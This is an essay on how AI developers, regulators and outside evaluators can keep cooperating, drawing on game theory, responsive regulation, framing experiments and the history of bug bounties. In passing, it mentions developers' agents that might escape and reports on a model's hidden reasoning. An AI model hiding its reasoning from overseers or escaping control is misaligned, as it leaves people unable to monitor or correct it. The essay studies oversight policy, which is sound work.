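- A permanent blacklist deters minor cheating, but a company already on it has no reason to reform.
- Cooperation is harder when the two sides rarely meet. The US workplace safety agency had 1,515 sites per inspector, while California's milk inspectors, who had a more cooperative reputation, had 63.

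The first result implies that suing developers that report their own failures may discourage others from reporting theirs. But Scholz built his model from hypothetical payoffs and left measuring real ones to a later article, so the model is better for showing what could go wrong than for predicting how often it will.

### What one misunderstanding can do

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer cooperates by giving an evaluator real access, and the evaluator cooperates by checking its facts with the developer and reporting fairly. In each round, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

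Both sides also retaliate permanently. If w is the weight they give the next round, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − w), while exploiting the other side once is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is worth at least as much as exploiting if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

If one side mistakes an honest act for a hostile one in 10% of rounds, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average and then ends for good, even though nobody cheated. For example, an evaluator publishes a finding that the developer's safety team has approved, but nobody told the chief executive, who thinks it is an ambush.

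| Response to a hostile act | Rounds misread | Average run of cooperation | Long-run share of time spent cooperating | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hostility | 10% | 10 rounds | Falls to zero | 0.56 |
| Two hostile rounds, then a fresh start | 10% | 10 rounds | 83% | 0.72 |
| Permanent hostility | 2% | 50 rounds | Falls to zero | 0.51 |
| Two hostile rounds, then a fresh start | 2% | 50 rounds | 96% | 0.64 |

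Forgiveness restores cooperation, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating, so both sides have to care more about the future. A single hostile round would not deter anyone, because a cheat would gain two points at once and lose only two later. Clearer signals, by contrast, make cooperation last longer and also reduce how much both sides must care about the future.

If w reflects only the chance of another round, 0.72 means the relationship lasts between three and four rounds on average. When a developer hires an evaluator for one test and may never work with it again, the expected relationship is shorter than that.

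The example overstates evaluators' power by assuming that both sides can hurt each other equally. In practice, a developer can withdraw access, while an evaluator can do little except tell the public.

### Escalating in steps

In 1992 the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built on Scholz's work in a theory they called responsive regulation, which arranges penalties in a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, and moves up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a licence only if the company keeps refusing to comply. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down. The regulator should rarely need the harshest penalties, but companies must believe it would use them.

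Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that a friendly regulator might be captured by the companies it regulates. They wanted public interest groups to get the same information as the regulator and to join its negotiations with companies. An evaluator with employee-level access could do some of this work, if it were free to report what it found.

Governments need measures between a request and a ban, because officials without them tend to do nothing or overreact. The US federal government has few such measures for AI. The Commerce Department's testing centre can only ask a developer for access or warn it about a flaw, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain within weeks of the talks failing. The EU's AI Act allows more gradual escalation, since the Commission can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then impose a fine.

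Starting with persuasion makes less sense when the first violation could be a catastrophe. A regulator can only warn a factory about a leaking pipe, but it shouldn't do the same with a developer whose agents are about to escape. It needs the power to respond to dangers like that with some of its harshest sanctions from the start.

### Resistance and dismissal

Regulators can also provoke the behaviour they are trying to stop. Valerie Braithwaite, a social psychologist at the Australian National University, studied how nursing home managers and taxpayers in Australia viewed the authorities that regulated them. She distinguished two kinds of defiance. Resistant people object to how an authority uses its power but accept that it should have some, and fairer treatment can regain their cooperation. Dismissive people don't accept the authority at all, so fairness does much less to change their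 minds.

From 1998, the Australian Tax Office told about 42,000 investors in tax-avoidance schemes that their deductions were invalid and demanded back taxes, with penalties and interest. Many had relied on professional advice, felt that the office was treating them as cheats, and refused to pay. In 2002 the office offered to drop the penalties and interest, and most investors settled. The savings obviously helped, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of treating people with respect.

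In AI, the researchers who signed the September letter asking for better terms were resistant in this sense, because they wanted to work inside AI companies under different rules. A campaigner who thinks no company should build advanced AI is closer to dismissive. An official who calls both "doomers" misses the difference, and may treat people who would accept a reasonable offer as if nothing could satisfy them. But Braithwaite's evidence came mostly from surveys of people facing a regulator, so applying it to evaluators is conjecture.

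### Does the name of the game matter?

It is unclear whether words like "doomer" make cooperation harder, but psychologists have tested something similar by changing only the name of a game.

In the best-known experiment, which Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published in 2004, American students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The rules were the same for everyone, but some students were told it was the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". Players were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the community name, according to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*. Their reputations for being cooperative did not predict what they did, and people who tried to predict it underestimated the effect of the name. The researchers also ran a version with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

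Later results were weaker and less consistent. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists the main ones. Liberman and colleagues found a difference in cooperation of 34.6 percentage points among 48 people. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, found 18.5 points among 448, and Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, found 10.7 among 204. In a study of 52 people by De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, players cooperated 8.9 points less in a "community" game than in a "banker" game. The average of the four, weighted by sample size, is about 16 points, less than half the original figure. Most experiments that compared a special name with a neutral one found no significant effect.

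Ellingsen and colleagues also tried to find out why the name matters. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should do so however they play the game. But the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of them controlled her own choice. The name seems to change what people expect the other player to do, and Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that it doesn't trigger a desire to cooperate. The test is indirect, because someone who moves first still has to guess how the other will respond.

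Other experiments support this. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, described the same choices as either giving or taking. The wording changed people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual result, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs. So a name can raise or lower cooperation, depending on what it leads people to expect.

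The 2023 paper also reports a new experiment in which 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four. The community name produced higher contributions than the Wall Street name over ten rounds, but not in a one-off decision. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* describes two experiments in which moral labels raised cooperation only when partners punished those who exploited them. Friendly labels may therefore have little effect without the threat of punishment.

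Subtler cues may have no effect. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin repeated an experiment in which people unscrambled sentences containing words about cooperation or competition before considering a prisoner's dilemma. The original study, with only 56 participants, reported a clear effect. In the 2018 replication, with 346 participants, the words did not change how people saw the game, what they expected of others, or what they planned to do.

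None of these players stood to lose a job or a billion-dollar product, and the labels described the game rather than the opponent. But if labels work through expectations, they should matter most to people who have never dealt with the group being labelled. An official who knows METR only as a "doomer" organisation may expect an ambush. Anthropic had worked with METR for years and had seen how it handled drafts and secrets, so it learned nothing new from the word. Evaluators can shape the expectations of people who don't know them by publishing their rules on drafts, corrections and confidential material before a test begins, and then visibly keeping to them.

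### How software companies came to pay hackers

The most encouraging precedent is software security, where companies went from threatening outside testers to paying them.

In July 2001, FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas after he gave a conference talk on weaknesses in Adobe's protection for e-books. Adobe had complained about his employer's software but stopped supporting the prosecution after protests. A jury acquitted the employer in 2002. In 2005, Cisco went to court over a researcher's talk on flaws in its routers. In 2008, Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards, but by the end of the year it had dropped the case and agreed to work with them.

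Companies often ignored researchers' private reports, so some researchers published the details without warning, which forced the company to act but also helped attackers. Companies therefore saw researchers as reckless, while researchers saw companies as negligent, and both views had some basis.

Under the compromise, a researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline, whether or not the company has fixed it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. The deadline gives the company time to respond and lets the researcher keep the threat of publication without surprising anyone.

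Companies were slower to start paying for reports of flaws. Netscape offered rewards for reports of flaws in its browser in 1995, but few companies copied it at the time. Google began paying for them in its Chrome browser in 2010, Facebook started a programme in 2011, and Microsoft followed in 2013.

In April and May 2016 the US Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, a programme that invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws that nobody had reported before. The programme cost about $150,000. Roughly half of that went to the hackers, a little over $500 per flaw. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said hiring a company to do the same work would have cost more than $1 million. The department limited its risk by registering the participants and keeping sensitive systems off limits. That November it published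 a permanent policy under which people could report flaws in its public websites without fear of legal action, provided they followed the rules.

Several things made the change possible, but they happened over the same years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Computer worms such as Code Red in 2001 and Blaster in 2003 made insecure software a public embarrassment for Microsoft. Threatening researchers didn't remove the flaws, which they could still publish anonymously or sell to brokers. Disagreements were also easy to settle, because a company could usually reproduce a flaw and check whether a patch closed it. Firms such as HackerOne, which ran Hack the Pentagon, handled the rules and payments, so a company didn't have to trust each stranger who wrote to it.

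AI evaluators have fewer of these advantages. They can't examine an unreleased model without permission, and a finding such as "this company's monitoring is too weak" is much harder to verify than a security flaw in a website. As one would expect, reconciliation has come first in the kind of AI testing that most resembles software security. Developers already pay outsiders for jailbreaks, but nobody offers a reward for showing that a safety framework is inadequate. The law could also help, as the Pentagon's policy did. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators to California's governor.

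### Seven conditions that harden hostility

The theory, the experiments and the history suggest that seven things turn a disagreement into lasting hostility. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and the events of 2025 and 2026 don't fit all of them.

| Condition | What the claim mainly rests on | Fit with AI events of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication without warning | History | Good, but few cases |
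| Ambiguous rules | Theory and history | Good, but few cases |
| Punishing go-betweens | Conjecture | Mixed |
| Partisan labels | Experiments with volunteers | Poor for developers, unclear for officials |
| Litigation | History | Poor, unless the lawsuit is about the testing |
| Competition | Theory | Mixed |
| Public incidents | History | Mixed |

#### Surprise and ambiguity

The Information's story about Astra's hidden reasoning took OpenAI by surprise. The company looked for the source of the leak and dismissed two people who had been talking to outside evaluators. Anthropic was more cooperative after METR's unfavourable review of its February risk report. Five months later it gave METR employee-level access, though it had also made a public pledge by then.

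The dismissals also show how unclear rules can cause confusion. Korbak and OpenAI disagree about his use of Signal, and a written list of approved channels would have made a misunderstanding less likely. In the illustrative game, this corresponds to a smaller share of misread rounds.

#### Go-betweens and labels

People who have worked in both government and AI companies can explain each to the other, so punishing them is likely to make misunderstandings more common. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to lead CAISI, and was pushed out after four days. Giving up the equity was an expensive way to show good faith, but it didn't keep him in the job.

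But CAISI signed agreements with three more developers within weeks of his removal, and METR got its agreement with OpenAI six weeks after Korbak's dismissal. Organisations can evidently keep cooperating after losing a go-between. Nobody has measured whether fewer people now want such jobs.

Hostile labels have also done little so far to prevent cooperation. METR gained access after officials and their allies attacked people like its staff as doomers. Officials may respond differently from developers, because some of them benefit from the conflict. In Scholz's model, a regulator that gains enough political support by being strict will be strict however well the company behaves. If it gains enough by being lenient, companies can safely evade the rules. In both cases the company has no reason to cooperate, and better evidence won't help much.

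#### Lawsuits

Anthropic's case fits worst. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic had two unresolved lawsuits at the time over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and that the government planned to phase out Anthropic's products within six months.

Anthropic may have carried on for several reasons, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most. It was suing over decisions by the Pentagon, whereas CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI had also tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and found flaws worth fixing. Walking out would have supported the government's claim that Anthropic was an unreliable partner. The day before the announcement, the administration was reported to be considering compulsory reviews of new models, so refusing a voluntary test might have brought a compulsory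 one closer.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't fit either. Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments. OpenAI must have negotiated them earlier, but the investigation that led to the lawsuit didn't stop the company from letting more outsiders in.

Lawsuits seem to do the most harm when they target the testing or criticism itself, as in Boston in 2008 or when X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A researcher can't easily cooperate with a company asking a court to silence her. OpenAI's subpoenas were closer to these lawsuits than to Anthropic's contract dispute, because OpenAI sought critics' private conversations about a bill.

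#### Competition and public incidents

Scholz expected companies under financial pressure to care less about the future, and he cites work which found that firms falling behind their peers are the most likely to break the law. The race to release new models could have the same effect, and it seems to leave evaluators less time. The four days that SecureBio got with Astra are consistent with this. But developers also compete for trust, which seems to help evaluators. Altman promised them employee-like access only after Amodei had done so, and might not have otherwise.

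Public incidents have also led to both hostility and cooperation. Scholz observed that an agency under pressure after a catastrophe may crack down on every company, including those that had cooperated. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit, and Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests after its own incidents. But the break-in also brought METR into OpenAI, and the September pledges followed it. The computer worms of the early 2000s similarly helped push Microsoft to work with outside researchers, though the change took several years.

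Scholz's model suggests an eighth condition, doubt about whether the relationship will last. If a company expects cooperation to stop benefiting it next year, it has less reason to cooperate now. CAISI still had no permanent legal standing when it announced the May agreements, and it had changed directors within the previous month. Five developers signed anyway, perhaps because they expected some part of the government to test their models for years, whatever it was called.
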